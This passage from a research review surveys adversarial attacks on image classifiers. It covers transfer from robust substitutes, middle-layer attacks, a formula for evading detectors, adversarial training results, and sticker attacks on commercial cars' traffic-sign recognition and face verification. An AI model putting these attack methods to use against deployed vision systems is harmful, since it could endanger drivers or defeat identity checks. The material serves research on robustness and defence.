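The explanation predicts this correlation, but the correlation was measured on five architectures and one source network. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 could share both its data features and some of its bugs, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two makes the images transfer, or how much of the transfer comes from features. Nakkiran's experiment is better evidence of cause, because his attack avoided shared patterns and its images almost stopped transferring. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer depended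 on whether two networks arranged their features in the same way.

Networks can be similar in several ways. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that adversarial images transferred more between detectors of AI-manipulated images when the detectors shared an underlying architecture, pretraining or training data. Shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and data mattered more for another. The study did not measure the detectors' gradients or representations, so its explanation for this pattern is an interpretation.

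### Fragile parts of visible things

A non-robust feature could be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would look at, or a small piece of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of the whole dog. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) describe such pieces as entangled with robust features and set out to show that networks learn them.

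In one experiment, researchers trained a network on a fixed-target set, which teaches it non-robust features. They then tested it on images that had been filtered through a second, adversarially trained network and so should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the first network should score at chance or below. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how robust the filtering network was. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%.

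The CIFAR-10 margin is small. The ImageNet margin looks larger, but Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%, which is right only if the nine classes are equally common. This grouping contains far more kinds of dog than of anything else. The filter also lets some non-robust features through, which Crawford and colleagues explained by much the same idea as entanglement.

Entanglement affects whether an attack transfers between models. A dog has many small parts that predict "dog", and two ordinary networks may learn different ones. An attack that alters only the parts one network uses will then fail on the other, but altering the whole dog or its more robust parts should affect both.

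### Why a robust network makes a better substitute

Springer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to build adversarial images on ResNet-50s that had been adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets, then showed the images to ordinary networks with other architectures. Targeted images built on an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly failed to transfer, but success rose dramatically when the ResNet-50 had been trained with a budget of about 1/16, which is less than a third of one brightness step if spread evenly over the pixel values. Untargeted attacks, which transfer more easily, improved slightly. The gains faded at larger training budgets.

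In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), the same three researchers repeated the test on ImageNet. They gave each of 1,000 photographs a random target class and attacked a ResNet-50 for 300 steps, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks classified the resulting images as their target classes.

| Training budget of the substitute (ℓ2) | VGG16 | ResNet-50V2 | EfficientNet-B4 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
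|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 15.3% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 64.5% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Training the substitute with a budget of 0.1, about a fifteenth of a brightness step per pixel value, roughly doubled the success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on the vision transformer. The CLIP result is the most surprising, because CLIP learned from captions and the substitute from class labels. Images from an ordinary substitute almost never fooled CLIP, while those from a slightly robust one did about a quarter of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues found similarly poor transfer between ordinary supervised and self-supervised networks.

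A network trained to resist adversarial images can still be good at producing them, because it resists only tiny changes. An attack budget of 16/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 24, some 240 times the training budget of 0.1, so the attack still succeeds on the substitute. On an ordinary network, the attack follows the gradient to whichever pattern is easiest to reverse, which may be one that few other networks use. Slight adversarial training removes the most fragile patterns, so the attack has to alter sturdier ones, which other networks are more likely to share.

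Too much robustness undoes the advantage, probably because the substitute then ignores patterns that ordinary networks rely on, and an attack on it leaves those patterns alone. Springer and colleagues checked this with representation matching, the attack that Sabour and colleagues had used, on a budget of 16/255. They altered photographs until the substitute's representation of each was close to that of an unrelated target photograph. They then measured, in a different network, the cosine similarity between the representations of the altered photograph and its target, averaged over 9,900 pairs. For VGG16 it was 0.33 with an ordinary substitute, 0.53 with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again with a budget of 5. For the vision transformer it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and fell back to 0.09. (They give no figure for unaltered pairs, so the levels are not comparable between networks, but the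 rise and fall within each one is clear.)

They conclude that ordinary networks may have few features in common, which seems to conflict with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Both can be partly right, because an attacker can change a label using only a few shared features that are easy to reverse, while two networks' whole representations match only if they share most of their features.

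Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested more architectures, with four small substitutes and eight larger targets. They trained each both normally and adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs after an untargeted attack at 16/255, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Substitute | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
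|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets were fooled least by images built on ordinary substitutes and most by images built on adversarially trained ones. These targets were less accurate on clean images, at roughly 59% to 69%, but that does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of substitute. Awad and colleagues explain the result with maps of the pixels that influenced one network's decision. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. The maps illustrate the explanation but cannot establish it, because they come from only one architecture. Ordinary substitutes also did well when the target was a larger model from the same family, as with DenseNet121 and DenseNet201.

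### Disturbing a middle layer

Most of these attacks target the class scores, the part of a network most closely fitted to its own decision. Middle layers compute features such as textures and object parts, which tend to be similar across architectures. An attack that disrupts these features should depend less on how one particular network combines them.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), from 2021, is a clear example. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe it in a review of more than 100 transfer attacks. It lowers a weighted sum of the activations in one middle layer:

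minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: Σ Δⱼ · fⱼ(x + δ), summed over all activations j in the layer

Here fⱼ is an activation and Δⱼ is its importance, meaning how fast the score of the correct class rises as the activation increases. The attacker measures this rate on several copies of the image, each with random pixels masked out, and averages the results. The attack suppresses activations with positive Δⱼ, which support the correct class, and strengthens those with negative Δⱼ, which count against it.

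The averaging is meant to help the attack transfer to other models. Suppose one activation has rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 on three masked copies, and another has 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2. On the first copy alone, the second activation looks more important. After averaging, the weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so the attack concentrates on the first activation, which supports the class whichever pixels are missing. Such an activation probably responds to the object, and another network that recognises the object should have a similar one. Rates that vary widely between copies are more likely to reflect this network's reaction to particular pixels.

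Attacking a middle layer does not guarantee that adversarial images will fool other models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FIA images built on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a simple attack on the class score. Against a vision transformer, FIA succeeded 12.6% of the time and the simple attack 14.5%. A 2024 successor, the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), tries to separate activations that matter only to the substitute model from those likely to matter to other models. It fooled VGG-16 94.1% of the time and the vision transformer 52.7%. The weights given to activations evidently matter at least as much as the decision to attack a middle layer.

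Suppressing the evidence for one class also gives little control over which class the model predicts instead. As a targeted attack, BFA produced the chosen class only 24.8% of the time on the ResNet-50 used to build the images and 4.2% on VGG-16.

### Which attacks transfer best

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and, unless stated otherwise, a ResNet-50 as the substitute. The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled the ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6%. Repeating it for ten small steps raised the rate on the ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. The longer search fits the perturbation to quirks of the substitute, much as a network can overfit its training data.

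Adding momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients, raised the rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. Many later attacks average gradients over nearby or altered images, or look for regions where the loss is high and flat. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' observation that bugs sit in narrow pits while changes to data features do not.

The review sorts the attacks into six families. The table shows the best attack in each family, with success rates averaged over three other convolutional networks and over four transformers.

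| Family | Best attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only, for comparison | MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Averages gradients over transformed inputs | OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Alters the substitute or its gradient calculation | DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Improves the gradient steps | MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| Trains a generator of perturbations | LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% |
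| Uses another objective, often in a middle layer | BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Attacks several substitutes at once | MBA | – | 71.0% |

(The last attack used all four convolutional networks as substitutes, so none remained as a fair test.)

OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, is clearly ahead in the benchmark. DRA fine-tunes the substitute so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. This resembles using a slightly robust substitute, which the benchmark does not include. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS between adversarially trained classifiers, so a well-chosen substitute can replace an elaborate method. Transfer was weak whenever either network was not robust, which fits the decline in transfer that Springer and colleagues saw with heavily robust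 substitutes.

These rates all depend on a large perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual choice for ImageNet. They also count every wrong answer, including any the network would have given without an attack.

### Claims that did not hold up

Several attacks presented as advances did worse than older ones when Wang and colleagues tested them side by side. VMI-FGSM (2021) had an average success rate of 52.7% over 13 networks and defences, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM (2022) and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM (2024). Among attacks that transform the input, DEM (2020) averaged 68.1% and MaskBlock (2025) averaged 41.8%. Wang and colleagues blame selective comparison. Some papers left out strong earlier methods, and some compared input transformations only with attacks from the weaker gradient family. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically,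 and Fairly* (2023), had already criticised unfair comparisons and the use of too few substitute and target models.

Other testing practices can make an attack look stronger than it is, even when it isn't compared with other attacks. Some researchers test perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, though a real attacker has to save the image to a file, which rounds them. Some use older published weights for ResNet networks, which are less robust than the current weights. Wang and colleagues do not measure how much either practice raises success rates, so their evidence shows that published rankings were unreliable but not how inflated the success rates were. They also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, because averaging over many copies of an image multiplies it.

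### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Adversarial images built on a convolutional network transfer less well to transformers than to other convolutional networks, but the gap has narrowed. With momentum alone, the success rate on transformers was less than half that on convolutional networks. With OPS, the two rates are four percentage points apart. The plain vision transformer is usually the hardest to fool. Swin and Visformer, which build in some of the local processing of a convolutional network, are easier.

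Adversarial images built on a vision transformer fool convolutional networks almost as often as they fool other transformers. LL2S, the strongest attack that used a vision transformer as the substitute, fooled four convolutional networks 84.3% of the time on average and three other transformers 85.8% of the time.

Targeted transfer remains much weaker than untargeted transfer. L2T, the best method on average, produced the chosen class for 80.5% of images on VGG-16 and 41.5% on the plain vision transformer. L2T is an untargeted method adapted for targeted attacks, and its average of 56.6% is higher than the 41.3% of the best input transformation designed for them. Wang and colleagues write, however, that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than adapted ones.

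## How far can training remove the weakness?

Adversarial images transfer between networks, so hiding a classifier's weights is not enough to protect it. Most work on defence therefore tries to change the network, mainly through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this has raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 75%.

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features, so an attacker has to change an image more to fool it. But the network's categories still differ from human ones. Salvatore and colleagues found that even in their most robust networks, the region of image space assigned to each class had far more dimensions than real photographs of that class. Images sampled from these regions began to match human perception only for the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions.

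### The best results so far

Many researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The network ranked first for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a slightly better result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but it was not on the leaderboard. The best published ImageNet result appears to come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, who trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights.

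| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, the original method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best earlier network listed by Wang and colleagues | 78.9% | 59.6% |
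| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Some higher figures reported for CIFAR-10 are overestimates or are not comparable. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations. Its developers added it to Bartoldson's network and reported 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the network scored without it.

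*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy under attack for a defence that uses random computations and no adversarial training. The best earlier randomised defence in the comparison had 71.29%. Randomness makes gradients unreliable, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages them over 20 random runs. An attack that averages over more runs might lower the 76.63%. RobustBench does not accept randomised defences, because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, so the result is not a record under its rules.

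### What robustness costs

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unmodified images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this drop for 186 networks from RobustBench. Researchers often publish a robust network's accuracy on unmodified images without giving the same architecture's accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel collected the missing figures. The comparison includes only networks whose exact architecture had a published figure for ordinary training.

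| Dataset and budget | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

The true losses may be larger. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 had extra training data, which would probably have helped the ordinary networks too. On average, the ten most robust networks were less accurate than the best ordinary network of any kind by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 points on ImageNet.

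Adversarial training also needs much more data than ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add synthetic ones from diffusion models. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a vision transformer for a fixed time. With real images only, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.4% clean and 73.8% robust accuracy.

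Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much. Training their best network took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training in two stages, first on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels with one or two attack steps, then briefly on full-size images with three. The second stage raised a small vision transformer's robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. They estimate that training their largest network without such shortcuts would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Web images come with captions but no class labels, so they trained the network to match each perturbed image to its caption's representation from a CLIP text network.

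The savings let them test the effects of network size and data separately. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, a somewhat weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Vision transformer | Training images | Computation, relative to first row | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million | about 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
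| Huge | ImageNet plus 13 million | about 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | ImageNet plus 400 million | about 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | ImageNet plus 1.3 billion | about 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained only on ImageNet, the huge network was just 0.2 points more robust than the large one, although it needed about three times the computation. With 13 million more images and the longer training schedule, it was 2.2 points more robust.

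### Can a network's representation show how robust it is?

Robust accuracy only shows whether a perturbation changed the label. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far perturbations move an image's representation. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them adversarially, with three types of one-step attack and five budgets. For each network, they projected the representations into three dimensions and calculated

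displacement = average distance between an image and its perturbed copy / typical distance between two clean images

The three types of training ranked in opposite orders by accuracy and by how far the networks' representations moved. Networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy when tested with that attack, but their representations moved the most, by up to 0.23 on average. At the largest budget, only 30% of perturbed images still had their clean version among their ten nearest clean neighbours.

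Much of this conflict comes from the choice of test. The ℓ∞ attack rescales the gradient so that only the largest change to any pixel equals the budget, while the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget. An undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the first attack and 23.2 under the second, so the ℓ∞ networks faced an easier test. When all the networks faced the fast gradient sign method at the largest budget, the two measures agreed:

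| Training | Accuracy lost under attack | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.41 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.30 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 32.6 points | 0.21 |

Ismalej and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and displacement, and displacement helped expose an uneven comparison here. But the evidence comes only from three-layer networks, one simple dataset and one-step attacks, so it does not yet show that geometry can predict which large classifier will withstand a stronger attack.

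### Attacks that training did not cover

A network trained against one kind of perturbation gains some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but their largest ImageNet network kept 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 75. The best earlier networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 56.2% and 33.8%.

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so a budget of 75 can turn 25 black pixels white in an image of about 50,000 pixels. The network was therefore much weaker against a few large changes than against many small ones. The ℓ2 budget overlaps more with the training attack, because an ℓ2 change of 2 spread evenly across the image alters each value by 1.3 of 255 brightness steps, well within the 4 steps used in training.

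Training against small perturbations does not reliably protect a network against larger or visible changes. Crawford's adversarially trained network lost most of its robust accuracy when the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255, and Zhou and colleagues' style attack fooled a PGD-trained network more often than PGD did.

### Do robust networks classify like people?

Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks on images that show visible objects and are not limited to small changes from a photograph. They took four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two classes, A and B, and searched for an image x that minimises

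−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give. The result is low only when the first classifier is confident in A and the second in B. Generating the images with BigGAN kept them somewhat natural. An evolutionary search proposed inputs to the generator, kept the better ones and sampled new inputs near them, so it needed no gradients.

The researchers made 1,008 images using eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people classified them online as A or B and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image, and the responses of the other nine predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people largely agreed.

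Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it. Even where all ten people agreed, the rate was 45.3% to 54.5%. The average has to be close to 50%, because the two classifiers being compared disagree about every image and a person's choice always matches exactly one of them. The more informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others. If one had human-like borders between classes, people would have agreed with it more often, and simulations by Reznik and colleagues show that the rate could have reached about 86%.

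They also tested 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is better evidence of a general difference between robust classifiers and people, since the design did not guarantee it. The images may still be unusually hard for robust classifiers, because they came from a search for images on which such classifiers disagree. Across the 17, neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack correlated significantly with how often a classifier agreed with people.

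Hoak, Li and McDaniel found a similarly weak link in a broader comparison of 144 models on 105 benchmarks of performance and similarity to human or neural responses. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to the training images, and Reznik and colleagues conclude that it does not directly guide where the borders between classes should lie further away.

### Detecting adversarial images

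A classifier that still makes mistakes could be paired with a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Some detectors check whether the prediction survives blurring or a reduction in the number of colours. Others look for unusual activations inside the network. Many work well on images from attacks that ignore the detector, but an attacker who knows about it can search for an image that fools both:

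maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

L is the classifier's loss for the correct class y, D is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If D is a neural network, the attacker can follow its gradient as well as the classifier's. Unusual activations are not a reliable sign of an attack either, since Sabour's attack avoids them. A detector tested only against attackers who don't know about it can therefore seem much more effective than it is.

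A detector that uses a classifier's activations also stops working properly when its owner replaces the classifier, because the new network arranges its activations differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem with a detector that turns activations from several stages of the classifier into short lists of numbers, combines the lists according to their similarity, and computes a suspicion score. For a new classifier, the method keeps the part that combines the lists and trains only new input layers and small, limited corrections.

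In tests on three image datasets and three changes of classifier, using four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, the transferred detector separated clean from adversarial images better overall than a detector trained from scratch. Its advantage was largest when the two classifiers had different designs and there was enough data. Training from scratch remained competitive when data were scarce.

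This result is more credible because the test attacks were designed with knowledge of the detector, but another attack might succeed where these four failed. The overall measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that an adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. It does not show how many false alarms a user would face. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it raises about 100 false alarms for every adversarial image.

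### Will scale close the gap?

Of every 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, Wu's network classifies about 96 correctly without an attack and 75 under attack. Some of the 25 it gets wrong under attack may be impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the adversarial images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original label, such as a perturbed horse that no longer looked like a horse. Attacks on robust networks are especially likely to produce such images, because they have to change sturdier features. If the estimate is right, a classifier that labeled every image as people do would score about 90% under attack. The study was small, so the 10% is uncertain.

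Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but not E. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more than their best network used. They conclude that progress will require better algorithms and architectures, and attacks that produce only valid images.

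The forecast extends a curve far beyond the data and assumes one family of convolutional networks. Wu's transformer has already passed Bartoldson's best result, but by only 1.3 points. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were running out at over a billion images. They raised robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous best, using about 12 times the computation. They take this as evidence that scale will work for adversarial training, as it has for ordinary training.

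Some researchers expect a lasting trade-off between clean and robust accuracy and attribute it to the data. In an artificial task designed by Tsipras and colleagues, for example, more training images cannot remove the trade-off. Salvatore and colleagues expect that networks will not become robust until the regions they assign to each class have about as few dimensions as human categories. Their evidence from trained networks is a correlation, which does not show that the extra dimensions cause the vulnerability.

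Every robust network in Bunzel's comparison had lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary one, but on ImageNet the average shortfall fell from 25.0 points for networks published in 2019 to 13.7 for those from 2024. Wang's network is 7.1 points behind, and Wu's is 3.7 points behind on CIFAR-10. Larger networks and more data have so far raised clean and robust accuracy together, so a good part of the apparent trade-off came from training on too little data. The rest will disappear only if fragile patterns add no information once a network has learned all the sturdy ones. Otherwise, an ordinary network with the same data and computation will stay more accurate on clean images.

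## What does this mean for classifiers in use?

Even the best-trained classifiers are misled by some patterns. An attacker can put such a pattern in front of the camera, or an ordinary scene can happen to contain one. Casper and colleagues made a classifier mistake a bee for a fly by pasting a traffic light into the image, but someone who photographs a bee in front of a real traffic light might get the same label.

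To judge the risk of chance errors, an operator needs to know how often the scenes that cause them occur. That frequency hardly matters for an attack, because the attacker creates the scene. The risk of an attack depends on whether anyone has the means and a reason to carry it out.

### What test accuracy leaves out

Suppose a certain kind of scene always fools a classifier and appears in one image in 100,000. A test set of 50,000 images has a 61% chance of containing no such scene. If it contains one, the error lowers the measured accuracy by 0.002 percentage points. A service that classifies ten million images a day would receive about 100 of these scenes daily, and an attacker who knew about them could send only these scenes.

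Test images tend to come from the same sources as training images, so a misleading association often holds in both. If cats usually sit in cartons in the training photographs, they probably do in the test photographs too, so treating a cat as evidence for "carton" improves a network's test accuracy.

To measure how classifiers fail on unaltered photographs, researchers have to collect such failures on purpose. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, all of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Other networks failed on them too. In tests that OpenAI published in 2021, a ResNet-101 and a CLIP model both scored 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test, but on ImageNet-A the ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP 77.1%. Google's CoCa, also trained partly on captions, reached 90.2% on ImageNet-A in 2022.

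Larger and more varied training data can evidently remove many natural failures, and ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the difference between the two networks. But a good score on ImageNet-A does not protect a classifier against an attacker. A model from the same CLIP family classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

### Stickers on traffic signs

The best measurements on commercial products are of traffic-sign recognition, in which a car's camera reads road signs and shows them to the driver. A hiding attack puts a sticker on a real sign so that the system misses it. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that isn't there.

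*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Until recently, such tests covered one car at a time. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks, which aim to keep a sign from being detected, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, made by leading brands in the United States.

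They rebuilt RP₂, SIB and FTE, the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made stickers for each attack using two publicly available object detectors as substitutes. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both. This gave five combinations of car and sign, and 30 tests, each driven three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

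| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful tests on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time overall, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two that succeeded were both on stop signs and on the same car, and they worked on all three drives. Every attack on speed-limit signs failed on that car. The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked, so the published rates did not predict which attack would succeed. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer and did not disclose which car it was.

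The low rate is only partly reassuring. The team drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, which gave each car about 22 seconds to notice a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 mph it would have had under four seconds, and a hiding attack could be easier at that speed because it has to work for the whole approach. The team also tested only on sunny afternoons. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the cars of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

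### How a car's memory changes the odds

A classifier in a product usually receives many frames of the same object, and the product's design determines how they are used. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its position. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, whereas a fake sign only has to be stored once.

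They turned this into a formula. Let d be the distance at which the car normally detects the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to store a detection. The approach then contains m = d/(v·t) chances to store the sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate during stretch j, the estimated success rates are

hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

An attack that hides an object must succeed in every stretch of frames, while one that makes an object appear needs to succeed in only one. With five independent stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing succeeds 96.9% of the time. Most earlier papers averaged success over frames, which would give both attacks a score of 50%.

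The team then printed the attacks and measured them outdoors with white-box access to the detectors. The table compares the usual average over frames with the estimate for a car that keeps signs in memory.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so a car that remembers signs would nearly always detect it as it approached. The estimates depend heavily on t, the time the car needs to store a sign, which the researchers did not know precisely and varied between 0.05 and 1 second. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP₂ a success rate of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if t is half a second. Both are far below its average success rate across frames.

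Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on the real cars, but their own results make this doubtful. The one car without a memory resisted all six attacks, and the one car that the stickers fooled had one. The unknown software in the cars probably matters at least as much.

Memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. SIB's appearing attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% on average against six other detectors, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for its hiding attack. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the reassuring 6.67% figure applies only to the harder attack.

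### What else weakens an attack outside the laboratory

In a digital test, the attacker sets the exact value of every pixel the classifier receives, whereas a physical attacker can change only objects in front of the camera. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, reviewed 94 physical attacks and named lighting, distance, shape distortion and the limits of the camera as the main obstacles. They attribute the relative neglect of physical attacks to these obstacles, although they consider such attacks the more realistic threat.

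Adversarial patterns work less reliably in physical scenes partly because the camera's angle and distance vary. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, a flat pattern looks half as wide, and at three times the distance it covers a third as many pixels in each direction. Fine detail disappears first, including the faint patterns that digital attacks rely on. Attackers can search for a pattern that works on average over many views. Casper and colleagues made their printed patches this way, but how well the patches worked still varied widely.

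Attacks do not always weaken with distance. Two of the three hiding attacks on stop signs worked best beyond 20 metres, probably because a small, distant sign is already hard to detect.

Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker does not know the model and has to rely on transfer from another model or on queries to the target. Additional sensors can help if they measure something different. A sticker that makes a camera-based classifier misread a sign does not change the shape that a laser scanner measures, and a stored map might include a stop sign that the classifier misses. However, researchers have also attacked laser scanners and radar, so a second sensor makes an attack harder but not impossible.

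### Faces and satellite images

How realistic an attack is depends first on who controls the image. Face verification compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, for example to unlock a phone or let a traveller through a border gate. The system finds and aligns each face, computes a representation of it, and accepts the match if the two representations are similar enough. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes attackers who want to avoid being recognised from those who want to pass as someone else.

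Spoofing uses physical objects such as masks or replayed video, while perturbation changes the image itself. Perturbation is only possible for someone who can alter the image after the camera has taken it or supply their own file. Someone who uploads a photograph to open an account can do this. A traveller at a gate can't, so a mask or a pair of patterned glasses is the more plausible attack there.

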